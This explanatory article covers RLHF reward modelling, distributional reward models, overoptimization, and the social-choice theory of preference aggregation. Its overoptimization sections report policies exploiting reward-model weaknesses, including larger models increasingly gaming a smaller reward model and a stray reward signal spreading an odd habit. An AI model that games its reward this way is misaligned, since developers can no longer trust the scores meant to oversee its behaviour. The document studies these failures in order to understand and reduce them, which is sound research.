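# Distributional reward models and risk-averse optimization in language model alignment

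## How a learned reward steers a language model, and two ways it can be uncertain

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on human judgements, then tune the language model so that its responses score higher. An ordinary reward model outputs one score for each response, while a *distributional* reward model outputs a range of possible scores with a probability for each. A *risk-averse* objective then penalizes a response if its possible scores are widely spread or if the worst of them are very low.

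Distributional reward models and risk-averse optimization both address problems with scoring a response by a single number. People disagree about what makes a good response, and one number cannot represent that disagreement. The number can also be wrong, and tuning pushes a language model towards the responses whose scores are too high.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), divides it into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good responses that people wrote. Next, they collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In one of the survey's examples, an annotator compared two models' answers to the question of who is president of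 South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Comparing two answers is much less work than writing an ideal one, and it also works for qualities such as tone, where no single answer is correct. In the last stage, developers use these comparisons to tune the model further.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts words, and add one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices. If $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one, then

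$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of either choice, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance that the annotator picks the leader. Training adjusts the scores to make the $N$ recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

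A pair contributes 0.13 to the sum if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other response, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the comparisons that the scores get wrong influence the fit most.

Only differences enter the formula. Add ten points to every response to a prompt and the loss does not move, so a score has no meaning except beside another score. The formula also contains one $r$ for everybody. Liu and colleagues point out that this treats all annotators as sharing the same preferences, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values. If annotators split evenly over a pair, the best fit gives both responses the same score, whether the annotators were all indifferent or half of them felt strongly each way. (With mixed tastes the fitted scores in effect rank responses by a voting rule, the Borda count.)

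### Two ways of using the score

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

The alternative is to change the language model. Researchers then call it the *policy*, a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives each possible response a probability, and they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. A reward model is only dependable for responses somewhat like the ones annotators compared, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

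$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the tuned policy $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets how many points of reward are subtracted per unit of divergence, so a high $\beta$ keeps the tuned policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

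This objective has an exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The solution multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so a small error in the score can matter a lot. If the reward model overrates a bad response by two points, that error alone multiplies the response's weight by $e^4$, or about 55, at $\beta=0.5$, and by less than 3 at $\beta=2$. Real training only approximates this solution.

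Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses, by a distance of $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) use this distance to measure the amount of optimization in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. It grows slowly with $n$, from about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at 1,000 samples to about 10 at 60,000.

### Overoptimization

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. By 2022, people who tuned language models had often seen this happen, but nobody had measured it carefully, because reliable measurement takes a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the *gold reward*. This gold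 model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized against a smaller model's score, the *proxy reward*, and tracked the gold reward as they did so.

At first both rose. Then the gold reward peaked and fell while the proxy reward went on rising, and this is overoptimization. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward followed

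$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n the peak therefore comes at $d=a/2b$, and anything past it is wasted effort or worse. They had settled on the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted a run of up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit after the fact.

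Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it did no more than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Random noise in the proxy does not explain why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of gold, which is less than a full point but never negative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout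 the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Risk-averse optimization therefore needs a warning signal that works on unfamiliar responses in particular.

The gold model gave every response one fixed score, so the experiment includes reward-model error but no disagreement between people. Its main limitation, as Gao and colleagues say, is that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

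A follow-up has since worked out how far a given amount of data can take the optimizer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the task as picking a good item from many whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a divergence budget of $K$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant to any one prompt, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

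$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the rest, and the largest of $m$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. If $p$ stays fixed and the dataset is large, squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation. The bound also holds if the labels are noisy, but the analysis treats noise as chance variation around one true reward, so this result, too, concerns error rather than differences in what people want.

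### Learned rewards in 2026

Much of today's training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Learned rewards are still used for work that a program can't check. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on checkable rewards in 21 environments. It also uses a reward model learned from human preferences, both throughout that training and in a separate RLHF stage. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to check, it uses a generative reward model, which is a language model that judges responses against a written rubric. The generative reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) still learns from preference pairs, with a log-sigmoid loss much like the older Bradley-Terry loss.

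Checkable rewards alone do not seem to be enough for open-ended tasks. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), a model trained on chat prompts with a reward model did best on these tasks, far ahead of models trained only on checkable answers, and it kept up with them on checkable tasks. Language models judged the open-ended answers, and the advantage remained with a second judge.

Overoptimization remains a problem. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but Nvidia had a different experience with a 550-billion-parameter model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one. It also reports that reward models that reason before scoring reduce the problem but leave substantial failures. Nvidia's finding is an observation from practice,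 not a controlled experiment, but Gao and colleagues' comparison of two small policies also gave little basis for extrapolating to larger ones.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favored creature metaphors. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two thirds of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI says in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

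### Disagreement and ignorance

A reward can be uncertain in two ways. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise inherent in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which more data reduces. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives these usual definitions.

If half the annotators rate a response 1 out of 5 and half rate it 5, as they might for a blunt joke in reply to a complaint, the uncertainty about its rating is aleatoric. The average is 3, which nobody gave. Asking ten thousand more people would measure the split to within about a percentage point but would not remove it. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of data. For example, annotators may never have seen anything like tax advice written as a sea shanty. The reward model will still give the shanty a score, perhaps 4.6, because it shares some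 features with good responses, but that score could be far off. If a hundred people then rated the shanty and nearly all of them gave it a 2, little of that uncertainty would remain.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what information the reward model has. Suppose everyone who hated the joke had worked in customer service and everyone who loved it had not. Given each annotator's work history, a model could predict every rating, and the spread would vanish. Without that information, the same spread looks like noise. Researchers call such missing facts *hidden context*. It could explain much of the disagreement in real preference data, where Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from firmly held views, but the labels alone are not enough to separate them.

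### Summaries of a distribution

To choose between responses, a developer has to turn each distribution back into a single number. If a response has the ten scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the mean is 3.5.

The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, here 1.85. It counts spread above the mean as well as below. The *quantile* at level $q$ is the smallest score such that at least a fraction $q$ of the scores lie at or below it. The 20% quantile is 2, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 4. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $q$ is the average of the worst fraction $q$ of the scores. At 20%, it is the average of 1 and 2, or 1.5. If the lowest score were 2 instead of 1, the 20% quantile would still be 2, but the CVaR would rise to 2.

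Compare a duller response with eight scores of 3 and two of 4:

| | Mean | Variance | 20% quantile | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 3.5 | 1.85 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Duller response | 3.2 | 0.16 | 3 | 3 |

The first response scores higher on the mean, but the duller one scores higher on the quantile and on CVaR. The duller response also scores higher on the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance if $\lambda$ is above about 0.18.

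The calculation is the same wherever the ten scores come from, but the reason for caution depends on their source. If they are ratings from ten people, choosing the duller response is a decision about fairness, because it gives up some average satisfaction so that nobody is very unhappy. If they come from ten reward models trained for the same task (an *ensemble*, one proposed remedy for overoptimization), choosing the duller response assumes that scores are more likely to be wrong when the models disagree.

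Supporters of distributional reward models hope that the predicted distribution will represent real disagreement, so that a response that divides people gets a different distribution from one that leaves them all lukewarm. They also hope that risk aversion will protect against overoptimization by steering the policy away from responses whose scores are too high. The first hope could come true without the second. A reward model might predict very accurately how people will divide over familiar kinds of response and still give the sea shanty a narrow distribution around 4.6. Its risk-averse score would then be almost as high as its mean.

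## Theory: what a single score does with preferences that depend on hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why fitted scores follow the Borda count when preferences depend on hidden context, and why the top-scoring response can then benefit people less on average than another response. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it covers the effects of disagreement but not errors from having too few comparisons.

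### Utility with a missing variable

The model starts from a utility function $u(a,z)$, the value of response $a$ in hidden context $z$. The reward model receives $a$ but not $z$. Each comparison has its own $z$, drawn at random, and the annotator picks the response with the higher utility in that context, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is therefore

$$p(a,b)=P_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big]+\tfrac12 P_z\big[u(a,z)=u(b,z)\big].$$

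The hidden context $z$ includes anything that can change which response is preferred when the same pair is compared again. It could be a fact the annotator knew but the data omit, such as the day of the week, or it could be the annotator's identity. It could also be the objective. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so merging the two parts hides which criterion a rater used. Random error in how a person judges each response can also be part of $z$. The theory covers all four cases because it treats errors and real preferences the same way.

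### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating a response picked at random from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of candidates, where a response ties with itself:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b), \qquad p(a,a)=\tfrac12.$$

Theorem 3.1 states that Bradley-Terry fitting puts responses in exactly this order, provided that every pair is equally likely to come up and every response can have whatever score fits best. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference, and (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, which does not affect the order) this requires

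$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)\qquad\text{for every } a.$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$ if it is compared once with every other response. The right side is the number it actually wins on average. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. The fit matches each response's total but can be wrong about individual pairs.

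*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to hidden context, and their appendix has an example with three responses. Response A is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest. B is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and C is always worth 2.

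| | Average utility | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

In every pair, the response with the higher average utility wins most comparisons. B still gets the top score because it beats C so often. The best-fitting scores imply that A beats B about 46% of the time, but the true figure is 60%.

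### The college-aid example

Suppose a company builds an assistant for students applying to college and asks its customers which replies they find more helpful. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer replies about something else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this case in words, but it is easy to add numbers. Say that 20% of users gain 10 points from hearing about the grant and 80% lose 1 point. Mentioning it then has an expected utility of $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=+1.2$ relative to leaving it out. Yet only 20% of comparisons favor mentioning it. With two replies the Bradley-Terry model can match that share exactly, and the fitted difference in score is

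$$r(\text{mention})-r(\text{omit})=\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx-1.39.$$

The Borda counts are $(0.5+0.2)/2=0.35$ for mentioning the grant and $(0.5+0.8)/2=0.65$ for omitting it. This calculation doesn't use the 10 points, so the scores would be the same if they were 10,000.

Tuning then amplifies the result. With a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.5$, the exact solution divides the odds of mentioning the grant by $e^{1.39/0.5}$, or 16. An assistant that mentioned it in half of its replies before tuning would mention it in about 6% afterward.

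### Why strong preferences count for too little

Proposition 3.5 rewrites the Borda count as an average over hidden contexts:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big].$$

Here $F_z(u)$ is the fraction of responses with utility below $u$ in context $z$, with ties counting half. The Borda count averages this fraction across people, whereas expected utility averages the utility itself. With two replies, each person's preferred reply scores 0.75 and the other 0.25, so the reply that mentions the grant has a Borda count of $0.2\times0.75+0.8\times0.25=0.35$, as before.

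With many replies, ranks carry some information about how strongly a person feels, but not much at the extremes. If a person's utilities are roughly normal, a reply one standard deviation above average beats 84% of the others, compared with 50% for an average reply. Going from three standard deviations to four adds only about 0.13 percentage points. Severe harms get too little weight for the same reason. A reply that raises utility by one point for 60% of users and lowers it by ten points for the other 40% wins 60% of its comparisons against a neutral reply, although its average effect is −3.4 points. Ordinary preference learning is therefore not cautious, even if it sometimes favors bland answers.

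A simulation in the paper shows the effect in a trained model. The responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility is the number itself. From 0.8 up, the utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Average utility equals the number throughout, so the best response is 1. Its Borda count, though, works out at 0.55, the same as for the response 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average. (The disagreement here is simulated, and reward-model error plays no real part.)

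Preferences can conflict across queries as well as between people. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), the preferred strategy varies by query. The strategy with the highest total utility is never ranked first on any query, and the Borda count does not select it.

Maximizing expected utility may not always be the right goal for a reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous." Suppose 1% of users would gain 200 points from replies that insult some group, and everyone else would lose 1 point. The average is +1.01, so maximizing expected utility would select the insulting replies, while the Borda count would rank them lower. The arithmetic has the same form as in the grant example. To treat the two cases differently, one has to judge which gains should count, or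 doubt that one person's 200 points and another's 1 point are on the same scale.

### When the ranking does match expected utility

Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which the fitted scores rank responses by average utility. Let $\bar u(a)$ be the average utility of a response and $\epsilon(a)=u(a,z)-\bar u(a)$ the deviation that hidden context causes. The ranking is correct if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses and the difference between two deviations is sometimes close to zero. This is because a response with a higher average utility is then more likely to be preferred over any given alternative than a response with a lower one.

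Ordinary errors of judgement may come close to meeting this condition. The grant example is far from meeting it, because the utility of mentioning the grant is either 8.8 above or 2.2 below its average, while the utility of omitting it is always the same.

The condition also matters for risk-averse scoring. If every response has the same distribution of deviations, then adding a variance penalty or replacing the mean with a low quantile or CVaR lowers every response's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A correct distribution can therefore improve on the ordinary score only where hidden context affects some responses differently from others.

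### What comparisons cannot reveal

A better loss function would not solve the general problem, because no method that uses only comparisons, however many, can always recover the ranking by expected utility (Theorem 3.4). The proof uses two responses and two populations. In both populations, response $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, half the people value $b$ at 3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between $a$ and $b$, so their comparison data are identical. Any algorithm must therefore give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one.

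A distributional reward model trained on these comparisons has the same limit, because it must predict the same distributions for both populations even though the true ones differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without information about the annotators, no estimator that minimizes an average loss, as reward-model training does, can reliably recover how much the reward difference between two responses varies across users. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) likewise proves that anonymous two-way comparisons identify the overall direction of preference but not finer facts about what underlies a split.

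Real annotators may be less decisive than the ones in this model, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. If each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, someone who cares a lot votes more consistently than someone who hardly cares, so the votes contain some information about intensity. In the grant example, low-income students would almost always choose the reply that mentions the grant, and the others would choose it 27% of the time. The share of votes for mentioning it would rise from 20% to about 42%, and the score difference would shrink from −1.39 to −0.34, which still has the wrong sign. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem remains unless choice probabilities rise linearly with differences in utility.

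Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose noisily, with a parameter $\eta$ (they call it $\beta$) for how decisive they are. The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

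$$D=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is larger than $D$ but at most $D^2$. At $\eta=5$, where a user picks a response that is a full point better 99.3% of the time, $D$ is about 2.5 and $D^2$ about 6.4. The worst cases resemble the college-aid example, with a small minority that cares a great deal and a majority that is nearly indifferent. As $\eta$ grows, the votes show less and less about intensity and the bounds rise without limit, which fits with Theorem 3.4.

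Gölz and colleagues also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the lower bound $D$. It doesn't use a single score, and instead looks for a policy whose responses are preferred, on average, at least half the time over those of any other policy. This makes the best possible use of the comparisons, but it cannot recover information they leave out.

Asking each person for more than one comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, given certain assumptions about its structure. The result depends on those assumptions. For any fixed number of repeated comparisons per user, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that give indistinguishable answers but whose average utilities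 rank the responses in opposite orders.

### Uneven sampling and restricted models

Real datasets do not sample all pairs equally. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda theorem for any distribution of candidate responses, and a response's Borda count is then its probability of beating a response drawn from that distribution. The ranking therefore depends on which responses annotators saw. In the three-response example above, B ranks above A only if C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses. A developer could reverse the order of A and B by sampling C less often, even if every annotator's preferences stayed the same.

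This matters in practice because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. If C is a stock reply that appears in 20 wordings, the responses that beat it score higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide which responses count as similar.

Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects reduce each pair to its majority vote before fitting. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by a majority. A would then win the three-response example, which is the correct result by average utility. In the grant example, the change makes matters worse because it removes the 20% from the data. Something similar happens if each pair has only one annotator.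 *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF then respects pairwise majorities, but one annotator's vote is weak evidence of what the population prefers.

The assumption that every response can have its own best-fitting score is further from practice. A reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so it cannot adjust one without affecting others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is linear in fixed features cannot implement the Borda count. It also presents a theorem showing that such a reward, once fitted, can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. Large neural networks are more flexible than linear rewards, so the Borda count is probably a fair guide to how they rank responses, but it does not guarantee the order of any particular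 pair.

### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Three people prefer blue to red and red to green. The other two prefer red to green and green to blue. If all five are honest, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first. If two of the blue supporters pretend to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 wins and blue comes first with 6. An annotator can do the same to a reward model by marking down the strongest rival to a favorite answer.

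Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that keep each labeler's data separate. They prove that in the worst case a single strategic labeler can make one such method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by lying. They also prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case. They propose taking the median of the labelers' estimated preferences, which limits the effect of exaggeration and is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions.

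*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if utilities are linear in known features, annotators always choose the response they like better, and the comparisons in training match those in use. This is consistent with the color example because the two analyses assume different uses of the score. In the paper's setting, the finished model chooses between two options with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. A blue supporter who falsely votes for green over red then only makes the model choose green more often when the alternative is red, which that supporter does not want. If a developer instead searches for the highest-scoring response, as best-of-n sampling does, the false vote can help blue by lowering red's total. The result is therefore less reassuring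 the more strongly a developer optimizes the score.

Strategyproof rules can lose nearly all the achievable welfare if a small group has strong preferences and a large majority has weak opposing ones, as in the college-aid example. Wojtowicz and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. They did not find it in any of the four datasets, and the losses were limited. This suggests that the example is not typical of disagreement between people. However, they inferred the strength of each person's preferences from that person's choices, which may not show how much is at stake for someone who needs a grant.

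### What a distribution adds, and what it leaves open

Suppose a distributional reward model somehow learned that mentioning the grant is worth +10 for 20% of users and −1 for the other 80%. A developer could then see the conflict between users, which a score difference of −1.39 does not show. But the developer would still have to choose a rule for resolving it, and a risk-averse rule might not help the minority.

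In the first row of this table, omitting the grant leaves everyone at 0. In the second, omitting it leaves low-income students at −10, because they cannot afford college, and mentioning it leaves them at 0. In both rows, high-income students are at 0 if the response omits the grant and −1 if it mentions it.

| | Mean: mention | Mean: omit | 20% CVaR: mention | 20% CVaR: omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
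| Omitting leaves everyone at 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Omitting leaves low-income students at −10 | −0.8 | −2 | −1 | −10 |

The mean favors mentioning the grant by 1.2 points in both rows, but CVaR favors omitting it in the first and mentioning it in the second. Each user's gain or loss from the mention is the same in both rows, so both produce the same comparisons, and a developer could not tell from any number of them which row is right. Risk-averse scoring requires information about how well off each person is to begin with, as well as how much they care.

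Developers can use rules other than the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Copeland rule, for example, also requires only the pairwise win rates. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximizing average welfare subject to a floor on each person's welfare. In preference data from 2,387 annotators of language model responses, ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. To apply a floor, a developer has to estimate each person's preferences separately, so the data must record who made each comparison.

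## How reward models that output distributions are built, and what preference data can identify

A distributional reward model differs from an ordinary one mainly in its last part, a layer or small network that outputs a distribution over scores instead of a single score. The output can be a normal distribution, a categorical distribution over fixed score levels, a list of quantiles, or scores sampled from a diffusion model. Normal and categorical models can learn from comparisons alone, though comparisons leave part of the distribution undetermined. Quantile and diffusion models learn mainly from annotators' ratings of individual responses on a fixed scale.

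### A mean and a standard deviation

The simplest design gives each response a normal distribution, so the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. Siththaranjan and colleagues compute $s = \log(1+e^{f})$ from the model's second raw output $f$, because a standard deviation has to be positive.

Training on comparisons requires a formula for the chance that response $a$ beats response $b$. If their scores are independent draws, the difference is also normal, with mean $\mu_a-\mu_b$ and variance $s_a^2+s_b^2$. Therefore

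$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. The loss for each comparison, known as the probit loss, is the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that the annotator preferred. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) traces the formula to Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, which is older than the Bradley-Terry model.

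With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the formula gives 0.76. If the standard deviation of $a$ rises to 3, the probability drops to 0.62. A nearly even vote can therefore result from close means or from wide disagreement about at least one of the responses. In the Bradley-Terry model, it can result only from close scores.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) combines the two models. Its reward model also outputs a mean and a standard deviation, but the paper applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each possible pair of scores and averages the results over both normal distributions.

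Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, fit normal distributions to ratings instead of comparisons. Their data come from HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated responses on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. For a rating $R$, maximum likelihood gives the loss

$$\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}+\log s,$$

apart from a constant. The best $s^2$ is the average squared distance between the ratings and the predicted mean, so $s$ measures how far off the predictions usually are, whatever the reason.

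They also tried a second loss, which draws a score from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating. On average this penalty equals $(\mu-R)^2+s^2$, which is lowest at $s=0$ however much the ratings vary. The model trained with this loss was more accurate than the first on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two responses. So high accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned the right distribution.

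Lou and colleagues treat $s$ as aleatoric uncertainty. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by training three such models with different random seeds and taking the largest difference between their scores.

### Probabilities on fixed score levels

A categorical model doesn't assume a bell curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues use ten evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, and their model outputs a probability for each. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is then a sum over pairs of levels:

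$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_{i,j}p_i(a)\,p_j(b)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if level $i$ is higher than level $j$, 0 if it is lower, and ½ if they are equal. As before, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice.

Suppose there are only three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1. A divisive response might have half its probability on 0 and half on 1, while a bland one has all of it on 0.5. Each beats the other half the time, and the model can represent both exactly. The formula uses only the order of the levels, so comparisons cannot test the assumption that they are evenly spaced. Levels of 0, 0.1 and 1 would fit the comparisons equally well, but the bland response's mean would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, while the divisive response's mean would stay at 0.5.

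The training settings also affect the spread. To keep training stable, Siththaranjan and colleagues subtract 0.1 times the entropy of each predicted distribution from the loss. This term reaches its maximum of 0.23 when all ten levels are equally likely, compared with the 0.69 that an evenly split pair contributes to the loss. Some of the predicted spread may therefore come from the entropy term rather than from the annotators.

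They trained their normal and categorical models on HH-RLHF, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the original data, the prompt usually reveals whether the rater judged helpfulness or harmlessness, because most of the harmlessness prompts were written to provoke bad behavior. To hide the objective, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5's labels matched the human labels 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. The disagreement in this dataset therefore comes largely from the two sets of instructions, with some added by labelling noise, and only partly from differences between people.

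*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a newer categorical model that keeps the language model's own output layer and uses the probability of each rating as the next word. Its loss counts a tie against the preferred response. Moving some of that response's probability from rating $k$ to $k+1$ raises its chance of winning in proportion to the probability that the other response is rated exactly $k$. Training therefore pushes preferred responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom.

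To tie the ratings to absolute quality, the method labels some responses good, normal or bad and trains the model to place their probability in the matching part of the scale. The paper presents the variance of the resulting distribution as a measure of the model's confidence, and the distribution itself as a way to capture disagreement among annotators. A single distribution does not separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

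### What comparisons leave undetermined

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone do not fix a normal reward model. Take the example with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, where the preference probability is 0.76. Doubling all four numbers gives

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-0}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}}\right)=\Phi(0.71)=0.76,$$

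the same as before. Any other positive factor also leaves it unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean.

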